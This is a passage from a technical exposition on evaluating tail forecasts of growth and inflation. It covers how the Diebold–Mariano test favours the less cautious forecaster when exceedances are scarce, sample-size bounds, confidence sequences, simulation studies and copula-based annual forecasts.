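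Uniform superiority means a better expected score at every horizon. The test statistic is the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics for the individual horizons, signed so that positive values favour the forecast being tested for superiority. Quaedvlieg obtained critical values with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive dates to preserve the dependence over time and between horizons. The smallest of many statistics tends to be low, so these critical values are below the usual one-sided value of 1.645 and can be negative.

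*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2026) re-examines the statistic's distribution. Monschang and colleagues explain in their 2023 working paper that the bootstrap assumes the forecasts are equally good at every horizon. But uniform superiority is also false if a forecast is much better at all horizons except one, where it is only equal. The smallest statistic then almost always comes from that one horizon and is standard normal.

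With two independent horizons, for example, the 5 percent critical value would be 0.76 if the forecasts were equally good at both. But if one forecast is far better at one horizon and equally good at the other, a test using that value wrongly finds uniform superiority 22 percent of the time. With 20 independent horizons, the error rate would be 86 percent. Monschang and colleagues prove that the correct critical value is 1.645 however many horizons there are, which amounts to requiring a significant one-sided result at every horizon. They also found that Quaedvlieg's results on uniform superiority between direct and iterated forecasts were statistically invalid. The corrected test is conservative when the forecasts are equally good at several horizons, because it then finds superiority only if the statistics at all of those horizons are high by chance at once.

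Evaluating forecasts at more horizons does not add recessions to the sample. Forecasts issued one, four and eight quarters before a slump are all scored against the same outcome, so their tail scores depend on the same rare event.

### The part of the score difference known in advance

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, argues that the effective sample size in a tail comparison is the number of exceedances. To see why, write the quantile score at level α as

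QS(α) = α(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Subtracting B's score from A's removes y from the first term:

d = α(q_B − q_A) + max(q_A − y, 0) − max(q_B − y, 0).

The first part, α(q_B − q_A), depends only on the forecasts, so it is known before the outcome. The rest is zero unless the outcome falls below at least one of the two quantiles.

For A and B at the 10 percent level, the known part of the score difference is −0.128, which is A's lead in every year with growth above 0.718 percent. If growth is below −0.563 percent, the remaining terms add 1.281, so A trails by 1.153. Between the two quantiles the difference changes gradually, and the forecasts tie when growth is 0.590 percent.

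A year without an exceedance is still informative, but a hundred such years show only that exceedances are rare. The difference in CRPS, by contrast, changes with every outcome.

### Fourteen years of A and B

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that growth is above 0.718 percent in ordinary years and below −0.563 percent in recessions, and that years are independent. If the probability of a recession is p, the expected score difference is

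1.153p − 0.128(1 − p) = 1.281 × (p − 0.1).

The two forecasts are therefore equally good if p is 10 percent, and B is better if p is higher. The table shows what an evaluator would find over 14 years, the number of annual forecasts that Mogliani and Odendahl had. Negative values favour A.

| Recessions in 14 years | Probability if p = 10% | Probability if p = 20% | Total score difference | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
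| 0 | 23% | 4% | −1.79 | no finite value |
| 1 | 36% | 15% | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 26% | 25% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 11% | 25% | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 3% | 17% | 3.33 | 1.54 |
| 5 or more | 1% | 13% | 4.61 or more | 2.01 or more |

One recession can decide the ranking, because A leads if the record contains at most one and B leads if it contains two or more. If the chance of a recession is 10 percent a year, neither forecast is better, yet A leads in 58 percent of records. If the chance is 20 percent, B is clearly better, but A still leads in 20 percent of records.

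The Diebold–Mariano test does not solve this problem. In a record without recessions, A gains exactly 0.128 every year, so the estimated standard error is zero and the statistic has no finite value. Coelho counts this as a significant result for A. Real forecasts change from year to year, so the standard error is positive but often very small. If the gap between the quantiles averages 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.2, 14 years without an exceedance give a DM statistic of about −24. The evaluator would report overwhelming evidence for A only because a one-in-ten event did not occur in 14 years.

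### How many exceedances a comparison needs

A better test could not solve the problem completely. Coelho proves a lower bound on the data that any test needs, using the same two kinds of outcome. Suppose the forecasts are equally good if the chance of a recession is α, and B is better if it is α(1 + g), where g is the proportional increase. The average information per observation for telling these two cases apart, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most g²α/(1 − α). A test that errs with probability at most δ in either case needs total information of at least log(1/(4δ)), so the number of observations T must satisfy

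T ≥ [(1 − α)/(αg²)] × log(1/(4δ)).

Multiplying the number of observations by α gives the expected number of exceedances, which must be at least (1 − α)/g² × log(1/(4δ)). When α is small, this minimum hardly depends on the tail level, whereas the required number of observations grows in proportion to 1/α. The minimum depends mainly on the effect size g, and halving g quadruples it.

The next table sets g to 0.5, which makes recessions 50 percent more frequent than the stated level implies. It gives the lower bound for error probabilities of 5 percent, then the approximate requirements for a one-sided 5 percent test that counts recessions to have 80 percent power. The exceedances are the numbers expected if the stated level is correct.

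| Tail level | Lower bound: observations | Lower bound: exceedances | Count test: observations | Count test: exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | 5.8 | 252 | 25 |
| 5% | 123 | 6.1 | 539 | 27 |
| 1% | 638 | 6.4 | 2,830 | 28 |

For annual growth, even the first row requires two and a half centuries of data. Forecasting annual growth every quarter gives four times as many forecasts but less than four times the information, because the years they cover overlap.

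The outcomes in Coelho's proof take only two values, so extreme losses do not cause the difficulty. The bound applies to specific pairs of forecasts, and other pairs may be easier to distinguish.

### Why the test favours the less cautious forecast

When exceedances are scarce, the Diebold–Mariano test errs towards the less cautious forecaster. The known part of the score difference always favours this forecaster, who gives the higher of two lower-tail quantiles or the narrower of two prediction intervals. Coelho proves that, whichever forecaster is really better, the test finds the less cautious one significantly better with a probability of at least approximately (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of an exceedance in each period. This is the probability of a record with no exceedances, and it is about e^(−μ) when the expected number of exceedances is μ. With 1.4 expected recessions in 14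 years, it is roughly a quarter.

The bias persists even after a few exceedances occur. Suppose the record has 60 independent years, each with a 10 percent chance of recession, so that A and B are equally good. Each should then come out significantly better in 2.5 percent of tests. Instead, A does so in 5.3 percent, when there are at most two recessions, and B in 0.6 percent, when there are at least 13.

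The cause is skewness, since most years favour A by a little and a few favour B by a lot. If a record contains few recessions, the average favours A and the standard error is small. With many recessions, the average favours B, but the standard error is also large, which reduces the size of the statistic. The example satisfies Diebold's stationarity assumption, but the normal approximation fails because it needs many exceedances.

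The small-sample corrections don't fix this, because they adjust for error in the estimated variance and not for skewness. In the 14-year example, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction raises the number of recessions needed for a significant result in B's favour from five to six, but A still wins in every record without a recession. A bootstrap-t test is better suited to the problem. It resamples the score differences, recomputes the statistic each time and takes critical values from the resulting distribution, which reproduces the skewness in the record. Coelho found that this removed most of the distortion in simulations. But the test can only resample score differences that are in the record, so it doesn't help when the record contains no exceedances.

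Coelho's next result shows that the ordinary test's many rejections can't be defended as a sign of power, even when A really is better. A test is valid if it declares A better at most 2.5 percent of the time whenever A is not better. Given any distribution of growth in which outcomes fall below A's quantile at least 10 percent of the time, we can alter it by moving all of those outcomes below B's quantile as well. A is not better under the altered distribution, but the two distributions produce the same records as long as no exceedance occurs. On those records, a valid test must therefore declare A better almost as rarely under the original distribution as under the altered one.

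In the 14-year example with a 10 percent chance of recession, 23 percent of records have no recession. The Diebold–Mariano test rejects in favor of A in all of these, while a valid test can do so in at most about a ninth of them. The gap is wider further into the tail. If the forecasts are of 1% quantiles and the less cautious one is correct, 87 percent of 14-year records contain no exceedance. The Diebold–Mariano test then rejects in favor of the less cautious forecaster in at least 87 percent of records, while a valid test can do so in at most 16 percent.

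No valid test can show that the less cautious of two expected-shortfall forecasts is better, however long the record, without an assumption about how large losses can be. Evaluators score expected shortfall jointly with the quantile, and the score difference has no upper limit when the two expected-shortfall forecasts differ. Even if the less cautious forecast really is better, adding a tiny probability of a large enough loss reverses the ranking but almost never changes the observed record. Showing that the less cautious forecast is worse requires no such assumption. QS(10%) avoids this problem because its score differences are bounded.

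### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with probability at least 95 percent, every interval contains the true average score difference up to its own observation. An evaluator can therefore check the results every year and stop whenever the interval excludes zero.

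Coelho builds such a sequence from bets, much like the e-values for calibration. For a candidate value m of the true average, a gambler who bets that the score differences are higher has wealth

exp[λ Σ(d(t) − m) − V],

where λ sets the size of the bets and V is a penalty for variability. If m is the true average, this wealth is unlikely ever to become large. The lower end of the interval is the largest m at which the wealth, averaged over several values of λ, has reached a set threshold, and bets in the other direction give the upper end. The penalty increases only when there is an exceedance, because V measures deviations from the known part of the score difference. The number of observations this method needs therefore grows with 1/α, like the lower bound. Older methods based only on the range of possible score differences need more observations by a further factor of about 1/α.

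The guarantee holds for any distribution of outcomes and any dependence over time, provided the evaluator knows the range of each score difference before the outcome. For quantile scores, that range can be calculated from the forecasts. In Coelho's simulations, the sequence needed a record 1.9 to 3.3 times as long as the Diebold–Mariano test did for the same power, in settings where exceedances were plentiful and that test was reliable. The sequence typically needed about 130 to 240 outcomes outside the intervals to distinguish a correct normal interval from one whose ends were misplaced by half a standard deviation or less.

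To compare A and B, suppose a gambler stakes a dollar on A and reinvests everything each year. The stake grows by a ninth in an ordinary year and is lost in a recession, which is a fair bet if the chance of a recession is 10 percent. After 14 years without a recession, the gambler has $4.37. Evidence for A at the 5 percent level requires $20, which takes 29 years without a recession. A gambler who bet only part of the money each year would have some left after a recession but would take longer to reach $20.

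## Simulations of the tests in small samples

In a simulation, researchers choose the true distribution of the outcomes, so they can check whether a significant result is correct. They cannot do this with real forecasts, because the true distribution is unknown. To measure a test's size, they construct two equally good forecasts, generate thousands of artificial records and count how often the test finds a difference. To measure its power, they make one forecast better and count how often the test favours it. They can also count significant results in favour of the worse forecast. These counts have sampling error. If a test's true error rate is 2.5 percent, an estimate from 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

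### Overlap in records of 30 and 60 forecasts

Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2019), in *A Real-time Density Forecast Evaluation of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters*, simulated the Diebold–Mariano test on records about as long as the survey's. In one simulation, the outcome is a whole number from 1 to 21. One forecaster always spreads the probability evenly over 1 to 11 and the other over 11 to 21. By symmetry, neither forecaster is better overall, but the same one tends to win several times in a row, because an outcome below 11 is followed by one between 1 and 11, and an outcome above 11 by one between 11 and 21. The process restarts at regular intervals, which limits how far this dependence reaches.

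The table shows how often a nominal 5 percent test rejected equal accuracy in 10,000 simulated records. The score is the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for outcomes in categories. In the columns headed "dependent", the dependence reaches up to three periods, as in four-quarter forecasts issued every quarter.

| Test | 60 forecasts, independent | 60, dependent | 30, independent | 30, dependent |
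|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 7.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 20.2% |
| Fixed-b, 7 lags (5 for 30 forecasts) | 4.5% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Fixed-m, three longest cycles | 5.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.1% |

With 30 dependent forecasts, in a fifth of records the original test finds a difference that does not exist. The two fixed-smoothing methods, fixed-b and fixed-m, remove most of this distortion. Using only the two longest cycles lowers the last figure in the table from 8.1 to 5.9 percent but reduces power. Coroneo and colleagues recommend the settings in the table as a compromise. They found almost the same error rates with a different score, so in this design the choice of score matters much less than the choice of critical values.

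The corrections work well here because the forecasters are mirror images of each other, so large score differences are equally likely in either direction. The main difficulty is therefore estimating the variance of these differences. Differences in tail scores do not have this symmetry.

### Equally good forecasts of rare outcomes

Coelho's simulations compare two equally good interval forecasts. Each interval is meant to miss the outcome with probability α, and its score is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. One forecaster's interval is 15 percent narrower than the correct one, and the other's is wider by just enough to give both the same expected score. The outcomes are normal in one version of the simulations. In the other, they have heavy tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) and a spread that varies from period to period, and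 both forecasters know the spread in each period.

Coelho generated 1,000 records for each version and each of five values of α, from 20 percent to 1 percent, and applied the tests after 250, 1,000 and 4,000 forecasts. A two-sided 5 percent test should favour each forecaster in 2.5 percent of records. The table shows how often the test favoured the narrower interval in selected cases, ordered by the expected number of outcomes outside that interval. HLN is the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction.

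| Outcomes | α | Forecasts | Expected misses | Diebold–Mariano | HLN | Fixed-m | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1% | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Normal | 1% | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Heavy-tailed | 2% | 250 | 8 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Normal | 5% | 250 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 250 | 35 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
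| Heavy-tailed | 1% | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Normal | 20% | 250 | 69 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 1% | 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The error rate depends mostly on the number of misses. With heavy tails, 4,000 forecasts at the 1 percent level had about the same error rate as 250 forecasts at the 10 percent level. The rate was more than twice the nominal 2.5 percent in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in three heavy-tailed cases with more. The test favoured the wider interval in at most 2.8 percent of records, and almost never when there were few misses.

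The fixed-m method that came close to the correct size in the survey design lowers the worst error rate here only from 18.6 to 17.4 percent, because it does not correct for skewness. The bootstrap-t test's error rate is at most 3.6 percent in every case except the one with four expected misses. In several of the other small cases the test is conservative, with rates near 1 percent.

A forecaster needs about 250 independent forecasts, or more than 60 years of one-quarter-ahead forecasts, to see 25 outcomes below a correct 10% quantile. This is only a guide, because the simulation used intervals, and outcomes can fall outside an interval on either side. Outcomes also fall outside the narrower interval more often than they should. If outcomes are normally distributed and a forecaster puts the 10% quantile 15 percent too close to the centre, 14 percent of outcomes fall below it, and 25 such outcomes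 occur in about 180 forecasts.

The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test works well when there are plenty of misses. In another experiment with normal outcomes, Coelho compared a correct interval with one that was too narrow or too wide, using enough forecasts for an ideal test with known variance to have 80 percent power. The Diebold–Mariano test had 74 to 84 percent power, the bootstrap-t test had 68 to 88 percent, and neither ever favoured the wrong forecast. Even large errors require long records to detect. With this comparison, it takes about 210 independent forecasts to show that an interval meant to cover 80 percent of outcomes covers only 63 percent.

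Coelho also checked the confidence sequences that let an evaluator test after every observation. The sequence built from bets wrongly excluded zero in at most 0.1 percent of records. A simpler sequence based on a large-sample approximation did so in about 60 percent of records with normal outcomes and α at 1 percent, and in more than 70 percent with heavy tails. Most of these errors came early, when few misses had occurred and the estimated variance was too small.

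### Significant results for the wrong forecast

When exceedances are scarce, the test can favour the worse of two forecasts. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated one-day-ahead forecasts of value-at-risk, a low quantile of returns. Returns followed a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1. One forecaster reported the correct quantiles, and the other reported those of a normal distribution with the same variance. Bauer ran 50,000 simulations and evaluated the forecasts with the quantile score.

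At the 1 percent level, the correct quantile is −2.65 and the normal one is −2.33, so the normal forecaster understates the risk. With 251 forecasts, about a year of trading days, the test significantly favored the correct forecaster in 0.9 percent of records and the normal forecaster in 3.8 percent. With ten years of forecasts, it significantly favored the correct forecaster in only 15.2 percent.

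In a more realistic version, volatility changes over time and rises more after losses than after gains. Both forecasters know the volatility, but one again assumes a normal distribution. With 251 forecasts of the 1% quantile, the test favoured the wrong forecaster in 10.1% of records and the right one in 0.5%. Bauer traced the problem partly to the variance estimate, which was often too low in the records where the test favoured the wrong forecaster, even when it was bootstrapped.

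Scoring expected shortfall together with the quantile gives more power in long records but not in short ones. In the version with constant volatility, joint scoring raised power at the 1 percent level from 15.2 to 36.1 percent with 2,500 forecasts. With 251 forecasts, it raised the rate of significant results in favor of the wrong forecaster from 3.8 to 8.6 percent.

The results look much better at the 10 percent level. With constant volatility and 251 forecasts, the test favoured the correct forecaster in 18.2 percent of records and the wrong one in 0.1 percent. With 2,500 forecasts, power reached 76.8 percent. The higher level explains only part of this improvement. The correct 10% quantile is −1.08 and the normal one is −1.28, so the normal forecaster now overstates the risk. The test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, which here is the correct one.

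Another of Bauer's experiments allows a fairer comparison. One forecaster reports the correct quantile, and the other understates the risk by reporting the quantile for a higher level, such as the 20% quantile instead of the 10% quantile. The table pairs cases with the same proportional error and the same expected number of outcomes below the wrong quantile.

| Wrong forecast | Forecasts | Expected exceedances | Power |
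|---|---|---|---|
| 15% quantile in place of 10% | 251 | 38 | 18.7% |
| 1.5% quantile in place of 1% | 2,500 | 38 | 14.6% |
| 20% quantile in place of 10% | 251 | 50 | 61.2% |
| 2% quantile in place of 1% | 2,500 | 50 | 51.7% |
| 25% quantile in place of 10% | 251 | 63 | 91.8% |
| 2.5% quantile in place of 1% | 2,500 | 63 | 81.1% |

Within each pair, the power is similar even though one record is ten times as long as the other. This result supports Coelho's argument that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances, and it comes from a simulation that a different researcher designed for another purpose.

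Most macroeconomic records contain far fewer than 251 forecasts. With 60 independent forecasts, the test has about 19 percent power, under the normal approximation, to detect a forecaster who reports the 20% quantile instead of the 10% quantile. The true power is probably lower, because skewness makes the test less likely to favor the more cautious forecaster, who is correct here.

The problem remains when more models are compared. Bauer also simulated the model confidence set, a procedure that repeatedly tests a group of models and removes the worst until it finds no significant differences among those that remain. The procedure started with five models, including the true one, and ran each test at the 25 percent level. In the design with the heaviest tails, using 251 forecasts of the 1% quantile, it removed the true model in 22 percent of records and an otherwise identical model with normal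 shocks in 2 percent. For the 10% quantile, these figures were 6 and 60 percent, although here too the normal model forecasts a lower 10% quantile than the true model.

### Annual forecasts built from quarterly ones

Growth forecasters often have to decide whether to allow for dependence between quarters when they combine quarterly forecasts into an annual one. Mogliani and Odendahl do so with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint distribution. The forecaster first computes the PITs of past direct forecasts at each horizon and their rank correlations across horizons, then draws sets of normal variables with those correlations, one variable for each horizon. The standard normal distribution function turns each variable into a number between 0 and 1, and the forecast's quantile function for that horizon turns this number into a growth rate. Each set of growth rates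 is a simulated path, and their weighted sum is one draw of annual growth.

The forecast for each quarter stays the same, and only the correlations between quarters change. Setting them all to zero gives a joint forecast that ignores dependence.

The authors' analytical example shows how much this can matter. Monthly growth follows Y(t+1) = ρY(t) + ε(t+1), and the forecaster needs the total over h months. A shock with j months left, counting its own, adds 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(j−1) times its size to the total. The correct forecast variance is therefore

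σ² Σ [(1 − ρ^j)/(1 − ρ)]²,

where σ² is the variance of a monthly shock and j runs from 1 to h. A forecaster who ignores dependence adds up the variances of the monthly forecast errors instead, which gives

σ² Σ (1 − ρ^(2j))/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ at 0.6 and a horizon of 12 months, the correct variance is 59.8σ², while the variance that ignores dependence between months is 17.9σ². This is the earlier example in which allowing for dependence improved the tail scores by a larger percentage than the CRPS.

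Under the normal approximation, a two-sided 5 percent Diebold–Mariano test needs about 80 independent forecasts for 80 percent power with the CRPS and about 215 with QS(10%), even though the percentage gain is larger in QS(10%). With 50 forecasts, its power is about 60 percent with the CRPS and 27 percent with QS(10%). The two forecasts differ in spread, and every outcome contains information about spread, but QS(10%) uses little of it.

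Mogliani and Odendahl gave the forecaster a more realistic task in their Monte Carlo study. Quarterly growth depends on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and on a second variable. The shocks are normal, skewed, or skewed with moderately heavy tails. The forecaster ignores the second variable and estimates a separate forecast for each horizon from the last 200 quarters. A further 50 quarters provide the correlations for the copula. The evaluation covers 200 simulated quarters with one forecast every four quarters, so there are 50 forecasts at each horizon (one, two and three years). They repeated this 500 times.

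When the coefficient was 0.4 or 0.7, the copula improved the tail-weighted CRPS by about 5 to 15 percent and the CRPS by about 3 to 7 percent, compared with ignoring dependence. The results for QS(10%) were similar to those for the tail-weighted CRPS. When the coefficient was 0.1, there was little dependence to capture, and error in the estimated correlations made the copula slightly worse than ignoring dependence. The gains changed little as the number of quarters used to estimate the correlations varied from 25 to 200.

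The authors also compared both methods with the optimal forecast, which uses the true model and parameters. At the higher coefficients, tests rejected equal accuracy with the optimal forecast much more than 5 percent of the time for the forecasts that ignored dependence. They rejected it about 5 percent of the time for the copula forecasts, and the authors conclude that these were often indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

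The copula forecasts are less accurate than the optimal ones because they omit a relevant variable and contain estimation error. With a coefficient of 0.4, the omission raises the error variance one quarter ahead by about 12 percent. The hypothesis of equal accuracy is therefore false, and a rejection rate near 5 percent means that the test has almost no power against a difference of this size with 50 forecasts. A researcher with 50 years of real annual forecasts would face the same difficulty without knowing which forecast was optimal.

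### PIT tests

PIT tests can be applied to a single forecaster, and for one-step forecasts their size is close to nominal even in short records. Rossi and Sekhposyan simulated their versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests 5,000 times for each combination of record length and estimation window. In their baseline design with 25 forecasts, nominal 5 percent tests rejected correct forecasts 4.1 to 4.9 percent of the time.

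Two-step forecasts are harder to test because the PITs are dependent and the critical values come from an estimated covariance. With 25 or 50 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected correct forecasts in 4.6 to 12.3 percent of records, depending on the estimation window, and the Cramér–von Mises test in 5.5 to 13.5 percent. Even with 1,000 forecasts, the rates were around 7 percent. Neighbouring errors in this design have a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.75 for four-quarter growth forecasts issued every quarter, so the distortion could be worse for those.

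The power results are for 960 one-step forecasts, far more than most macroeconomic records contain. The forecaster issues a normal distribution with the correct mean and a variance of 1, while the errors follow a t-distribution. With three degrees of freedom, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests almost always detected the mistake. With five, they detected it in 48.5 and 43.9 percent of records, respectively.

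With five degrees of freedom, 3.4 percent of outcomes fall below the forecast's 1% quantile. Counting these outcomes would reveal the error in almost every record of 960, since the evaluator would expect about 10 and find about 32. The tests of the whole distribution fail to detect the error half the time because the PITs' distribution function never differs from the uniform one by more than about 0.03.

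Mogliani and Odendahl applied Rossi and Sekhposyan's test to their simulated annual forecasts. When quarterly growth was strongly dependent, the forecasts that ignored this dependence were too narrow, and the test often rejected them. It rejected the copula forecasts slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

A clearly inferior method also passed the test. The authors regressed annual growth directly on its own past value, which wastes information about the most recent quarters. In a simplified example with two half-years per year, the copula method's mean squared error for the coming year is roughly 20 to 40 percent lower than the regression's. Yet the PIT test's rejection rate was even closer to 5 percent for the annual regression than for the copula forecasts. The regression's forecasts are calibrated because they are wide enough to match their larger errors.

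### Breaks and rare crises

All of these simulations use a fixed data-generating process. Volatility changes from day to day in some of Bauer's designs, but it follows the same equation throughout. The copula's correlations are estimated from a period with the same dynamics as the evaluation period. In a real economy, quarterly outcomes may be more strongly correlated in a crisis than in the calm years used to estimate the correlations. The annual forecast would then be too narrow during the crisis, when the lower tail matters most.

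Bauer concludes that comparisons of extreme quantiles need several years of daily forecasts, but notes that a longer evaluation period is more likely to include a structural break. For quarterly growth, 250 forecasts would span more than 60 years, and a model that did better in the first half might do worse in the second.

The simulated exceedances are also more evenly spread than real ones. In Coelho's designs each outcome is an independent draw, given its spread, so 25 expected exceedances are 25 separate events. In real data, quarters of very low growth tend to cluster in recessions. If each recession produced four exceedances, 25 of them would come from about six recessions, and the test's distortion would probably be closer to that for six expected exceedances than for 25.

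None of the growth simulations includes a separate crisis regime like the one in the earlier example, where growth averages −4 percent in 2 percent of years. If crises in that example were independent from year to year, 36 percent of 50-year records and 75 percent of 14-year records would contain no crisis. In those records, the forecasts' behaviour in a crisis would not affect the scores or the PITs.

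## Comparisons of growth and inflation models

Researchers do not know the true distribution of real data, so they can compare forecasts only by their scores, and a few unusual years may account for most of the difference. Mogliani and Odendahl report three such comparisons with US data. In each, two methods combine the same direct density forecasts into a forecast for a longer period. One uses a copula to allow for dependence between horizons, while the other treats the horizons as independent and usually produces a narrower distribution. The table shows how much allowing for dependence improved the average scores.

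| Application | Forecasts | CRPS | QW-CRPS, both tails | QS(10%) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2002–2015 | 14 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 25% | No test |
| Annual inflation, 1986–2022 | 37 | 9% | 21% | 28% | All at the 1 percent level |
| 1,300 exercises with monthly series, 2005–2019 | 56–59 each | Up to about 5% | Up to about 10% | – | Most tests reject equal accuracy |

### Annual growth

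The growth application uses quarterly densities from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), which forecasts growth from its current value and an index of financial conditions. Mogliani and Odendahl estimated the copula from the PITs for 1993 to 2001. Then, at the end of each year, they forecast annual-average growth for the year ahead.

The 25 percent gain in QS(10%) is large, but one or two years could have produced it, since only 1.4 outcomes in 14 years are expected to fall below a correct 10% quantile. Let g be the distance between the two forecasters' 10% quantiles. As with A and B, the narrower forecast gains 0.1g when growth is above both quantiles, and the wider one gains 0.9g when growth is below both. If the distance were the same every year, the wider forecast would need two years with growth below both quantiles to come out ahead, because with only one it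 would gain 0.9g and lose 1.3g over the other 13 years. One year could decide the result only if the distance in that year was more than 1.44 times its average in the others.

The US had one recession in this period, from December 2007 to June 2009, so the result probably depends on 2008, 2009 or both. Mogliani and Odendahl plot the two densities for 2008 and point out that the wider one captured the downside risk better. They call this anecdotal evidence.

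The gain in QS(10%) is also larger than one would expect over a long record. Suppose the quarterly forecasts are normal with equal spreads, and their errors have correlations of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 one, two and three quarters apart. A forecaster who assumes independence then reports a standard deviation for annual-average growth that is 71 percent of the correct one. Correcting this should improve the CRPS by 2.4 percent and QS(10%) by about 8 percent. The reported CRPS gain is almost that size, but the QS(10%) gain is three times as large as expected, which one or two very bad years would explain.

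They would also explain why the QW-CRPS improved by only 2.3 percent. It gives both tails extra weight, and a wider forecast scores worse in the upper tail whenever growth is not unusually high. For example, suppose the wider forecast's 10% quantile is g lower than the other forecast's, and its 90% quantile is g higher. If, over 14 years, two outcomes fall below both 10% quantiles and none exceeds either 90% quantile, the wider forecast gains 0.6g on QS(10%) but loses 1.4g on QS(90%). Mogliani and Odendahl give QS(90%) for inflation but not for growth, so this explanation is an inference.

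### Annual inflation

For inflation, Mogliani and Odendahl forecast the year-on-year change in US consumer prices 1 to 12 months ahead. They used quantile regressions with up to 23 economic predictors and two lags of inflation, and re-estimated them each month on the previous 15 years of data. A penalty on the coefficients selected the useful predictors. They then turned the monthly forecasts into forecasts of average inflation for each calendar year from 1986 to 2022. The gain was 28 percent on QS(10%) and 15 percent on QS(90%).

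If a 10% quantile forecast is correct, only about four outcomes in 37 years should fall below it. When few outcomes fall below the quantile, the test tends to favour the narrower forecast. The wider forecast did better here, so that bias cannot explain the result.

The narrower forecast was also so poor that the record probably contained many outcomes beyond its quantiles. Neighbouring year-on-year inflation rates share 11 of their 12 monthly price changes, so treating their errors as independent is a serious mistake. Suppose the unpredictable part of monthly inflation is independent from month to month, with variance σ². The error in the year-on-year rate h months ahead is then the sum of h shocks. The average of the 12 errors has variance

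σ² × (1² + 2² + … + 12²)/144 = 4.51σ²,

but a forecaster who ignores the dependence calculates

σ² × (1 + 2 + … + 12)/144 = 0.54σ².

This forecaster's stated standard deviation is only 35 percent of the correct one. If the errors are normal, a third of outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile, or about 12 in 37 years. Allowing for dependence should then improve the CRPS by about 13 percent and QS(10%) by about 33 percent, close to the reported 9 and 28 percent.

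This makes the significant result credible, but mainly as evidence against a very weak competing forecast. In 2001 and 2011, the forecaster who ignored dependence gave zero probability to the inflation rate that occurred. Score differences between two sensible forecasts of inflation risk would be much smaller, and 37 years might not be enough to detect them.

### The 1,300 exercises

The largest application uses 101 monthly US economic series in five groups, such as employment, prices and interest rates. Mogliani and Odendahl drew 650 random pairs of series from different groups and forecast each series from past values of both, giving 1,300 target series. They converted monthly forecasts of cumulative growth into quarterly ones for up to four quarters ahead. They also varied the number of lags and started the data in either 1974 or 1984. Allowing for dependence helped on average at every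 horizon, and the gain grew with the horizon.

According to the article, "0.6-0.8%" of tests rejected equal accuracy with the QW-CRPS and "0.5-0.6%" with the CRPS. These must be proportions, meaning 60 to 80 percent and 50 to 60 percent, because Mogliani and Odendahl call the rates relatively high, and a test with a nominal size of 5 percent should reject far more than 1 percent of the time even if the forecasts are equally good. Most rejections favoured the copula.

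The gains are again about as large as the dependence alone implies. When monthly shocks accumulate, the errors of cumulative forecasts 10, 11 and 12 months ahead are nearly the same. Treating them as independent gives their average only 59 percent of the correct standard deviation, and correcting this should improve the CRPS by 5 percent. For forecasts one to three months ahead, the figures are 65 percent and 3.4 percent.

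The exercises provide far fewer than 1,300 independent pieces of evidence. Each series is the target about 13 times on average, and every evaluation covers the same 15 years, which contain a single US recession. The consistency of the results across series supports allowing for dependence when combining monthly forecasts of cumulative growth, but it provides little evidence about how well either method describes recession risk.

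### Financial conditions and growth-at-risk

A larger dispute in macroeconomics concerns whether financial conditions predict the lower tail of growth. The quarterly densities in the 14-year comparison come from the study that started it. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone measured financial conditions with the National Financial Conditions Index, a weighted average of 105 measures of financial activity. Positive values mean that conditions are tighter than average. They estimated quantile regressions of the form

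q(α) = a(α) + b(α) × current growth + c(α) × financial conditions,

choosing the coefficients at each level α to minimise the sum of quantile scores. They then fitted a skewed t-distribution, which has four parameters, to the 5, 25, 75 and 95% quantiles.

Tighter financial conditions lowered the low quantiles of future growth considerably but left the high ones almost unchanged. Current growth helped predict the median, but its coefficients did not differ significantly across quantiles. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, found the same asymmetry in 11 advanced economies, where the 5% quantile responded more to financial conditions than the median did.

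A normal distribution can produce this asymmetry if its mean falls when its spread rises. If tighter financial conditions lower the mean by m and raise the standard deviation by s, the 5% quantile changes by −m − 1.645s and the 95% quantile by −m + 1.645s. When m equals 1.645s, the 95% quantile does not change and the 5% quantile falls by 2m. Adrian and colleagues estimated a normal model of this kind and obtained a similar pattern. Their finding therefore requires financial conditions to predict both the mean and the spread of growth, but it does not require a skewed distribution.

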